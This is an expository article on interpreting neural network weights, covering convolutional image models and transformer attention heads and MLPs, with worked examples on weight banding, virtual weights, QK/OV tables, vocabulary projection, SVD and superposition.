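Even with unnamed colours, pictures of the weights revealed that nearly every neuron in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 has weights that form horizontal stripes. No single weight is unusual, so the pattern is visible only when the weights are seen together. Ludwig Schubert noticed it by accident and thought it was a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) found the same stripes in two other common classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

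The three striped networks average each neuron's activations over the whole image after the last convolutional layer, which discards information about where things were. AlexNet instead passes every position separately to its next layer, whose weights vary strongly with height in the image. Petrov and colleagues therefore suggested that stripes preserve vertical position before the averaging removes it. A horizontally striped filter distinguishes up from down but not left from right.

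They tested this by training a simplified network on altered versions of the task. Rotating all the photographs by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so the pattern comes from the images and not from a numerical fault. Removing the averaging made the stripes disappear, but it also gave the final layer 49 times as many parameters and made the network overfit. Averaging only from left to right removed the stripes from the last layer but not from the one before it, which surprised them.

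When Petrov and colleagues retrained the three standard networks from scratch, they got the same results, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without the averaging. The hypothesis is therefore plausible but incomplete. The pattern is visible only across a layer, so nobody would have found it by studying individual neurons. Explaining it, however, required training new networks as well as drawing the weights.

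### Labelling both ends of a connection

Researchers give weights context by labeling the neurons that the weights connect. In a convolutional layer, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A typical diagram shows this grid next to a generated image for each neuron, made by feature visualization, the gradient ascent procedure described in the first section. As labels, images can show small differences better than words can. GoogLeNet, for example, has several neurons for floppy ears that seem to respond to slightly different amounts of droop.

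*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses such diagrams to explain neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1. These neurons receive input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. When the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation, the 5 × 5 grid contains a curve of strong positive weights, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. At each point along its own curve, the later neuron is excited by a short piece of curve that runs in the same direction. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so they inhibit the later neuron.

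Placing many grids side by side makes families of neurons easier to compare. In a table with early curve detectors along one side and later ones along the other, the pattern of weights rotates with the neurons' preferred orientation. A table of grids that rotate together is much stronger evidence than a single grid, which might look like a curve by chance.

Another way to divide the weights is by position. At each position, a neuron has one weight per channel, and feature visualization can generate a single image for all of them. Together, these images form a mosaic, which for a neuron that detects cars shows windows above wheels. This mosaic shows what the neuron responds to in any photograph, whereas a similar mosaic of activations would show what the network detected at each place in one photograph. The method works badly when a neuron responds to several very different things in the same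 position, because one image has to represent them all.

Labels are also less useful when neurons have several meanings. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer but spreads cars over several neurons in the next, most of which seem to be mainly dog detectors. This is an instance of superposition, and it may save neurons, since later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one grid between them has to serve 25 pairs of meanings, and no label can separate them. (How often neurons really have unrelated meanings is disputed, as a later section explains.)

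### High-low frequency detectors

Grouping and labelling work best together, as in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which describes an unfamiliar type of neuron. Fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 respond when one side of their view has fine detail and the other is smooth. In photographs, this often happens at the edge of an object, such as a microphone's latticework, in front of a blurred background. It can also happen within an object, such as where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

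Test images showed that each neuron prefers a particular orientation, but not how the network produces that preference. The neurons might combine earlier neurons that are already oriented, or they might arrange unoriented texture detectors on opposite sides. The weights support the second explanation. Most of the strong inputs to each neuron fall into two clusters, which are the same for all these neurons. One cluster excites the neuron on one side, such as the left, and inhibits it on the opposite side, while the other cluster does the reverse.

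NMF recovers these clusters as two groups of channels. Feature visualization produces a finely detailed image for the first group and a smooth image for the second. The researchers checked this interpretation with artificial patterns at a range of frequencies and orientations. The first group responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, and orientation had little effect on either. The spatial patterns of the two groups are almost mirror images, as in the invented table of grass and sky.

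The same two groups appeared in networks without the narrow layer that InceptionV1 has at this point. Squeezing channels through that layer resembles the grouping that NMF performs, so it might have made the result look cleaner in InceptionV1 than it is. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet all have high-low frequency detectors about 30% of the way through. One exception to the account is an input neuron that already detects contrasts in texture. It should contribute a stripe of positive weights down the middle of a detector, but it acts as another high-frequency input.

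Grouping works less well in other cases. For a neuron that detects object boundaries, basic NMF puts detectors for high-to-low and low-to-high transitions in the same group, which makes the group hard to interpret. A group is also not a neuron, so no ReLU acts on it directly. If each neuron has its own groups, it is hard to combine them into a picture of the whole network.

The researchers usually draw only the largest weights instead. This leaves out a long tail of small ones, and *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on them. They could matter a great deal, since a hundred weights of 0.05 can together add more to a neuron's total than one weight of 2. An accurate drawing of the largest few weights can therefore omit most of what drives the neuron on some inputs.

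### Multiplying weights across layers

To see how neurons in distant layers are connected, researchers multiply the weight matrices between them. The result is a table of virtual weights, which *Visualizing Weights* calls "expanded weights". In practice, researchers remove each non-linear function or replace it with the closest linear one, then compute the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier ones. Because the modified network is linear, this gradient is the same on every input, so virtual weights depend only on the parameters. The next section covers similar products for transformers.

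Virtual weights can be simpler than the weights they come from. One InceptionV1 neuron detects black-and-white areas in the centre of its view. Its strongest inputs are several neurons that each distinguish black and white from colour, and their individual grids are hard to summarize. The virtual weights from one layer further back show the combined effect of these inputs: the neuron responds to an absence of colour in the centre. Virtual weights also help to skip narrow layers, whose few neurons often have several meanings because they compress so much information. The curve detector grids skip such a layer, so they too are products of weights that ignore one ReLU.

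Ignoring a ReLU can make a strong connection disappear. Consider a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The weights from x into the two neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights from both neurons to y are 1. The output y equals |x|, so it depends entirely on x. But the virtual weight from x to y, summed over the two paths, is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that x has no effect on y.

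| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | True y | y according to the virtual weight | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

For any nonzero input, exactly one of the two neurons is active, so only one path contributes to the output. The virtual weight adds both paths as if both neurons were active, so the two contributions cancel.

The same thing happens with the boundary detectors in InceptionV1. A boundary detector usually responds whether the detailed side of the boundary is on the left or the right. Let L and R be the amounts of fine detail on the two sides. In a simplified version of the circuit, one high-low frequency detector computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and the boundary detector adds their outputs. If L is 5 and R is 1, the two detectors give 4 and 0, so the boundary detector gives 4. If L is 1 and R is 5, it also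 gives 4. But the virtual weight from L to the boundary detector is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is the one from R.

In the real network, neurons that detect high frequencies strongly influence the high-low frequency detectors, which strongly excite the boundary detector. Both steps are clear in the ordinary weights, but the high-frequency neurons' influence on the boundary detector is almost invisible in the virtual weights across the two steps. A virtual weight near zero can therefore mean either that two neurons are unrelated or that their relationship changes sign with the context.

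*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes removing the non-linear functions as "not a great approximation" of the model's behaviour, but it gives a rough idea of what would happen if the neurons in between were active. The article also keeps positive and negative influences separate, which in the example with |x| would give +1 and −1 instead of 0. *Visualizing Weights* suggests finding the largest gradient between two neurons that any input could produce, which is 1 in this example. It also suggests computing the gradient on one particular input, or grouping the gradients from many inputs into typical cases. These last two methods would distinguish the two kinds of boundary, but their results depend on the inputs chosen.

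### How far to trust the labels

Most of these diagrams rely on feature visualization to name the neurons, so an error in the generated images would also affect how the weights are read. The main argument for trusting the images is causal, since the procedure changes a pixel only if that makes the neuron more active, so whatever appears in the result does activate the neuron. The dataset photographs that most activate a neuron can also contain things it doesn't respond to. If they all show boats, the neuron may be responding to the water around them.

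However, the image shows only what activates a neuron most, and no camera would produce it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations show almost anything without noticeably changing how it handles photographs. They also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a generated image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do.

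For each class, they compared the activations from the generated image with those from photographs in every layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the layers where they scored close to 0, the network's responses to a generated cat and a photograph of a cat were about as different as its responses to photographs of a cat and a pizza.

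This result is serious for anyone who treats a generated image as a typical input, but it applies less directly to weight diagrams. Geirhos and colleagues tested neurons in the final layer because each one represents a known class. Weight diagrams mostly label neurons in early and middle layers, which an image reaches after passing through fewer layers.

Feature visualization has a further problem in every layer, because the input that activates a neuron most doesn't determine how the neuron responds to other inputs. Suppose two neurons each take two inputs between 0 and 1. One has weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the other has weights 0.1 and 0.9. Both have their highest activation, 1, on (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, on (0, 0), so a perfect feature visualization would be identical for both. On (1, 0), however, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, a difference that is visible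 in their weights.

Geirhos and colleagues prove this in general. For neural networks, and even for simple weighted sums of two or more inputs, knowing where the activation is highest and lowest doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The guarantee does hold for functions as simple as a straight line with a single input. These are worst-case results, and trained neurons may be more predictable. They still consider feature visualization useful, but recommend using it to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as real photographs.

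This kind of mistake may already have happened. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, used generated images to argue that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts was not responding to anything the two had in common. Cammarata has since reinterpreted that neuron.

Feature visualization is a borderline case between pictures of weights and pictures of activations, so a weight diagram labelled with generated images is only partly a picture of the weights. The grid shows the exact weights, but the names given to the units they connect are hypotheses.

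Researchers can use the weights to test those names. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues studied generated images, photographs, artificial curves and rotated images, then examined the connections. The incoming weights formed curves, and the detectors fed into later neurons that depend on curves, such as circle and spiral detectors. Finally, they set all the weights of new curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, which would have been unlikely if the names had been wrong.

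## Reading a language model's weights

Anyone who visualizes an image network's weights has to label the neurons at both ends of a connection, and those labels may be wrong. A language model takes in tokens and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, so its inputs and outputs are already labeled. If we multiply all the weight matrices along a path from input to output, we get a table whose rows and columns are tokens, which we can read without interpreting any neurons first.

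### Two tables for each head

Elhage and colleagues derived these tables for small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. The simplest case has one layer. Write a token as a vector t with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The residual stream then starts as W_E t, where W_E is the embedding matrix. The score of a querying token t_i against a token t_j is the dot product of a query and a key:

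(W_Q W_E t_i) · (W_K W_E t_j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j.

The matrix in brackets contains only parameters. This is the head's QK table, and it holds a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, is in the middle. (In the two-token example of the first section, the embedding changed nothing, so M was both the QK matrix and the QK table.)

Once the head attends to t_j, it adds W_O W_V W_E t_j to the residual stream, multiplied by the attention share α_ij. The unembedding W_U then converts the result into scores for the next token. The product W_U W_O W_V W_E is the head's OV table, which gives the effect of attending to each token on the score of every possible next token. The model's complete output is a sum over paths:

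scores = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_heads Σ_j α_ij (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j.

The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads and depends only on the current token. It can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

| Matrix | Shape | With the dimensions of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | model width × vocabulary | 768 × 50,257 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | head width × model width | 64 × 768 |
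| W_O | model width × head width | 768 × 64 |
| Unembedding W_U | vocabulary × model width | 50,257 × 768 |
| QK table and OV table | vocabulary × vocabulary | 50,257 × 50,257 |

Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers sort the entries and read the largest. Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens: one that the head attends to, the current one, and a next token that becomes more likely. One of these patterns is "Israel", then later "K", then "nes", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Others reflect how the model splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the complete name and predict "alph".

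### A copying head

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, Anna, Ben, Cleo and said, and the embedding and unembedding change nothing. In the QK table, "said" scores 3 against each name and 0 against itself, and all other entries are 0. The OV table, with a row for each attended token, is

| Attended token | Anna | Ben | Cleo | said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
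| Cleo | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| said | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the text "Anna said", the second position puts e³/(e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95 of its attention on "Anna" and 0.05 on itself. The head therefore raises the score of "Anna" as the next token by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. An attention map shows the 0.95 but not the effect on the score, so it would look the same if the 2 were a −2 and the head made "Anna" less likely.

The map of "Cleo said" also has 0.95 in the same place, although the head now raises the score of "Ben". The fault is obvious in the OV table, even if nobody has run the model on a text about Cleo.

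Elhage and colleagues found faults by reading the tables. A head's score depends on the attended token and the current one, while its effect depends on the attended token and the next one, so no part of the head depends on all three together. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often saw such errors but did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions.

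### An eigenvalue test for copying

Copying was the most common behaviour in the one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect it without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An eigenvector of an OV table is a combination of tokens, such as plural words. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the combination's own scores, which is roughly what copying means.

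Three OV tables for two tokens show how the test works. Each column gives the effect of attending to one token.

| OV table | Eigenvalues | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | 2 and 2 | Each token raises its own score |
| [[0, 2], [2, 0]] | 2 and −2 | Each token raises the other's score |
| [[−1, −2], [4, 5]] | 1 and 3 | The first token lowers its own score |

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Judged by how far their eigenvalues skewed positive, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant extent, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the entries. The calculation takes little compute because the matrix products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the head's matrices can be multiplied in a different order to give a 64 × 64 matrix instead of the 50,257 × 50,257 table.

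The third table is a counterexample, since both eigenvalues are positive but the first token makes itself less likely. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal (here −1 + 5 = 4), so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, but not proof. Copying also isn't limited to single tokens. In slightly larger models, some heads carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun.

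### What the tables leave out

As in the two-token example, the tables determine only the scores, and a token's share of attention also depends on which other tokens are in the softmax. Heads also affect each other. A head may have a zero for a useful pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair.

Normalization also complicates reading the weights. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a typical transformer subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and bias. Researchers can merge every step except the division into the neighbouring weights, because the divisor depends on the input. If other layers double the standard deviation of the final vector, a head's contribution to every score is halved, although its OV table is the same.

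Attention scores also depend on the tokens' positions. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information to the queries and keys, and a few heads respond mainly to this information, so those heads' token tables explain little. Many later models, including Llama and Gemma, use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation. Their score is 1 if their rotation angles are equal, 0 if the angles differ by a quarter turn and −1 if they differ by a half turn. A head that uses rotary encoding therefore has a different QK table for every distance between two tokens. Its OV table doesn't change with distance, which is one reason the OV table is easier to read.

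The largest omission is the paths through several layers. A second-layer head reads a residual stream that the first layer has already changed, and Elhage and colleagues found a case where this matters a great deal. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the stream. A later head's keys can then contain the token before each position, which adds a term to its scores:

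t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W′_OV W_E) t_(j−1),

where W_QK is the later head's QK matrix and W′_OV is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices. If this table has large positive entries on its diagonal, the later head attends to whatever came after an earlier copy of the current token. If its OV table copies as well, it predicts that token again. On the text "A B … A", it attends to B and predicts B. Elhage and colleagues call this an induction head. The later head's own QK table would not reveal it, because the crucial term includes weights from another layer.

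They tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The eigenvalues of both tables were strongly positive, as they should be if the account is right. But because of a bug, they had underestimated how much the heads in this model work together. The corrected results showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

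Deeper models have far more paths. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can affect the later one's queries, keys or values. These tables also leave out the model's MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers.

### Projecting weights into the vocabulary

To read weights in a deeper model, researchers ignore the layers between those weights and the token embeddings. They take the dot product of each token's embedding with any weight vector as wide as the residual stream, then label the vector with the tokens that give the largest products.

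Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for the outgoing weights of MLP neurons. If a neuron has incoming weights k and outgoing weights v, its direct effect on the score of a token with embedding e is

f(x · k) × (e · v),

where x is the vector the neuron reads and f is the non-linear function. The first factor is the neuron's activation, and the second depends only on the parameters. Suppose e · v is 0.5 for "coffee". On a text where the activation is 3, the score of "coffee" rises by 1.5, which makes it e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely relative to a token the neuron doesn't affect. As long as the activation is positive, the neuron favours the same tokens in the same order.

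Geva and colleagues took ten neurons from each layer of two language models, GPT-2 and a model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The students assigned 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, they assigned 55.1%, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. The random vectors are an important control because people evidently find patterns in lists that have none. However, the students had no context and may have missed obscure patterns.

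Geva and colleagues tested the labels against the model's behaviour by picking ten neurons whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank" and fixing their activations at a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When a toxicity classifier chose ten neurons by their top tokens, the share fell only to 52.7%, so a large part of the effect depended on a person choosing the neurons well.

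*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's weights, including a neuron's incoming weights and both matrix products of an attention head. Reading the incoming weights theoretically requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but the paper used the transpose because the inverse spreads the information over so many tokens that a short list of the top ones represents the vector badly. Using the transpose amounts to taking the dot products described above.

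In GPT-2 medium, they found heads whose strongest token pairs concern gender, geography or parts of words, but they chose these examples by hand from 384 heads. To check this against data, they ran the model on 60 film reviews. The top tokens of each layer's most active weight vectors overlapped more with the top tokens of the residual stream after that layer than with those of a randomly chosen residual vector. They concluded that the weight vectors and the residual stream match "at least to some extent".

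The projection also makes different models comparable if they have the same tokenizer, because they then share a vocabulary. Their raw weights may look nothing alike, partly because rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read and write it, doesn't change the output. When Dar and colleagues compared two versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, the raw weights of their layers matched no better than chance. After projection, each layer mostly matched the layer at the same depth in the other model.

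They also used the vocabulary to connect the lower layers of one GPT-2 model to the top layers of another that had learned to classify film reviews. In 3 of 11 attempts, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The vocabulary evidently captures something the models share, but not enough to translate between them reliably.

### Singular vectors

Later in 2022, other researchers objected that the published examples were unusually clean and that most single neurons in GPT-2 gave incoherent lists. They instead used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which a whole weight matrix has its greatest effect. SVD expresses any matrix as a sum of parts. Each part reads one direction, multiplies the result by a number (the singular value) and writes it in another direction. For example, the matrix [[2, 2], [1, −1]] turns (x, y) into (2x +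 2y, x − y). Its larger part reads the sum of the inputs and writes it to the first output, and its smaller part reads their difference and writes it to the second, which isn't obvious from any single entry in the matrix.

The researchers projected these directions from GPT-2 medium's MLP weights and OV matrices into the vocabulary. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. The first direction of a matrix usually gave only a list of very common or very rare tokens. Random matrices produced no coherent lists.

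They spent about six hours judging 960 MLP directions by hand, and accepted a direction only if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted a theme. They accepted a larger share in deeper layers. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in three sizes of GPT-2, and it gave a meaning for roughly 70–80% of them. However, GPT-3 tended to produce themes that the tokens didn't support, so they needed a second prompt to reject bad labels. The later directions in each matrix were harder to interpret by hand, but GPT-3's labels didn't show this decline.

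Changing the weights was a better test. Removing a direction for fire from one head made "fire" much less likely after a prompt that called for the word, while removing other directions had less effect. Removing a direction for ice made "fire" more likely. But removing a single direction rarely changed what the model wrote, apparently because many layers do similar work. Reading weights as lists of tokens failed altogether on QK matrices. The researchers suspected that attention often depends on syntax, which such lists don't show well.

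The directions SVD finds can be arbitrary. The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]] stretches every vector equally, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are no better as singular vectors than (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). When two singular values are close, a little noise in the weights can mix their directions. SVD also returns only directions at right angles to each other, and no more of them than the matrix has dimensions, so it can't separate all the features of a layer in superposition.

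Researchers still use singular value decomposition (SVD) to interpret weights. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes it for MLP layers as an alternative to auxiliary networks, which take a lot of compute to train and only approximate the model. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers' weight matrices with those expected of random matrices, and finds clear departures among both the largest and the smallest. The singular vectors at both ends overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations. The smallest components therefore also reflect something the model learned from data, and reading only the largest risks missing it.

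### What a head would write

With top tokens and top directions, the reader has to guess what a head does. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) instead starts with a known relation, such as country to capital, and looks for it in every head. Its method, MAPS, computes each head's OV table as if the head were directly between the embedding and the unembedding. It then takes a list of pairs, such as France and Paris, and counts how often the second token is among the ten that the head promotes most when given the first. If this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, the head counts as implementing the relation. The top-ten cutoff is raised to 25 for Llama, which has a larger vocabulary, and is stricter for copying.

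Elhelo and Geva applied this method to 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. As one check, they ran the models on prompts like "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the score from these runs was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.45 for matching a work to its location. The correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt, so some heads behave differently in context.

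In the second check, they switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation and tested the model on questions that need that relation. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy. The last column gives its accuracy on other relations before and after the same heads were switched off.

| Relation | All heads on | Chosen heads off | Random heads off | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
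| Year to next year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that reading a large model's weights can predict its behaviour. The heads for capitals are necessary for naming capitals and make no difference to the other relations tested. The heads for comparatives are less specialized. In the Llama models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both comparisons.

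MAPS also found 25 previously unreported heads in GPT-2 small that copy names or do something similar. Earlier studies had traced the model on particular tasks, which may not have used these heads. Many heads have more than one function. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads with an identified function covered relations from more than one category, such as translation and grammar.

A list of relations will miss any that nobody thought to include. To search without a list, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens that each head's OV matrix amplifies most, with the five tokens that each of these promotes, and asked it to find a pattern. It found one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in two models. One head, for example, turned days into months and months into years. In a human study, GPT-4o correctly judged whether there was a pattern 80% of the time. It found far fewer patterns in early layers, perhaps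 because those layers prepare information for later ones and do not yet predict the next word.

MAPS uses only a head's OV weights, so it can identify a head that would write "Paris" after attending to "France", but not the texts in which the head attends to "France". It also handles only relations between single tokens, although in most of the cases tested, the scores predicted behaviour about as well for multi-token names.

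### Labelling features from weights

The same approach works for the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder feature reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another. Its direct contribution to a later feature is its activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. The dot product depends only on weights. *Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, which uses these dot products to label features without a dataset or a language model to write the labels.

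WeightLens first multiplies a feature's reading direction by every token's embedding and keeps the tokens whose products are extreme outliers, which for GPT-2 means more than four standard deviations above the average. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the list. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature. This last step is necessary because even if the products were random and followed a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass the threshold by chance. Since this step requires running the model, the labels don't come from weights alone.

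At least one token remained for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit Insights* compares the resulting labels for Gemma with labels based on activations, using about 250 features per layer. A language model given the weight-based labels was as good or better at writing texts that activate the feature. But the features were also active on more inputs that didn't fit the weight-based labels. A feature may respond to one word in every context and to other words only in certain contexts, and WeightLens detects only the first kind of response.

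WeightLens can't label features that depend entirely on context. These are most common in the middle layers of Gemma, where layer 12 has very few features tied to particular tokens. The share of labelled features also falls in the middle layers of Llama but not in GPT-2, and *Circuit Insights* suggests that rotary position encoding may be responsible. Activation-based labels also do poorly on the features WeightLens can't label, so these features may be harder to describe.

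### Weights that match an algorithm

All these methods interpret weights after training. Researchers can also work out in advance which weights an algorithm would need, then train a network and compare its weights with the predicted ones. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) did this for linear attention, which has no softmax, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*.

The task is to predict y from x after seeing a few examples of both. Each token is a pair (x, y), and y is 0 in the last token because the model has to predict it. Suppose x and y are single numbers and the starting guess is that y is always 0. The theoretical construction is

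QK matrix = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], OV matrix = c × [[0, 0], [0, −1]].

The first matrix compares only the x values, and the second carries over only the y values, with the sign reversed. Let the examples be (1, 2) and (2, 4), the last token (3, 0), and c = 0.2. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the layer adds 0.2 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −6 to the last token's second entry. Reversing the sign gives a prediction of 6. Starting from y = 0 × x, one step of gradient descent on the two examples with a step size of 0.4 gives y = 2x, which also predicts 6.

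When von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on many problems of this kind, the weights it learned matched the construction. A drawing of the two products is easy to read because the non-zero entries lie in the predicted blocks. Only the pattern and the overall scale have to match, since doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the output of linear attention unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that the trained models' predictions were very similar to those of gradient descent, so the drawing is not the only evidence.

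It is much less clear that language models learn from their prompts this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that the construction needs extremely sparse matrices. With ten inputs and one output, 10 of the QK matrix's 121 entries are non-zero, so 92% are zero. The share of zeros grows with the layer's width, and the paper puts it above 99.99% for the matrices it considers. For language models to learn this way, ordinary training would have to produce these very specific weights.

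## Large weights that serve no purpose

Each of GPT-2 small's token tables has about 2.5 billion entries, but the direct path's table is computed from an embedding and an unembedding that have fewer than 80 million entries between them. Training therefore can't set the table's entries individually. Changing one number in a token's embedding changes that token's connection to every possible next token, and some of the resulting connections are large but not useful. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists because features share dimensions and that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

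### Five features in two dimensions

In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. A network in superposition stores more than n features, so some of their directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of another. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add the condition that some decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

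Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to show when this happens. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector Wx and then tries to recover the list as

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

A network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

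Let A, B, C, D and E be the features in order around the pentagon, each with a vector of length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart. The virtual weights WᵀW are the cosines of these angles.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
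| D | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The network only has to copy each feature to its own output, so the intended circuit is the identity, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The actual table has −0.81 between A and both C and D because five arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. The task doesn't call for these negative weights, but someone who saw a heat map of the table would probably conclude that A strongly suppresses C and D.

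The ReLU and the bias hide most of the damage. Suppose every bias is −0.31.

| Active features | WᵀWx for A, B, C, D, E | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When A is the only active feature, the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero without reducing A. The bias cancels the positive interference of 0.31, but it also shrinks A to 0.69. Longer vectors could make up for this at one value of A, but not for every value. When A and C are active together, the network misses both and reports B, which is absent.

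Superposition is still worthwhile if such combinations are rare. With each feature active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 8% of inputs. On five inputs that each contain a different single feature at strength 1, storing two features and dropping three gives a total squared error of 3. The pentagon gives 7.5 without a ReLU, which is why a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, the pentagon's error falls to about 0.95, and adding the bias reduces it to 0.48.

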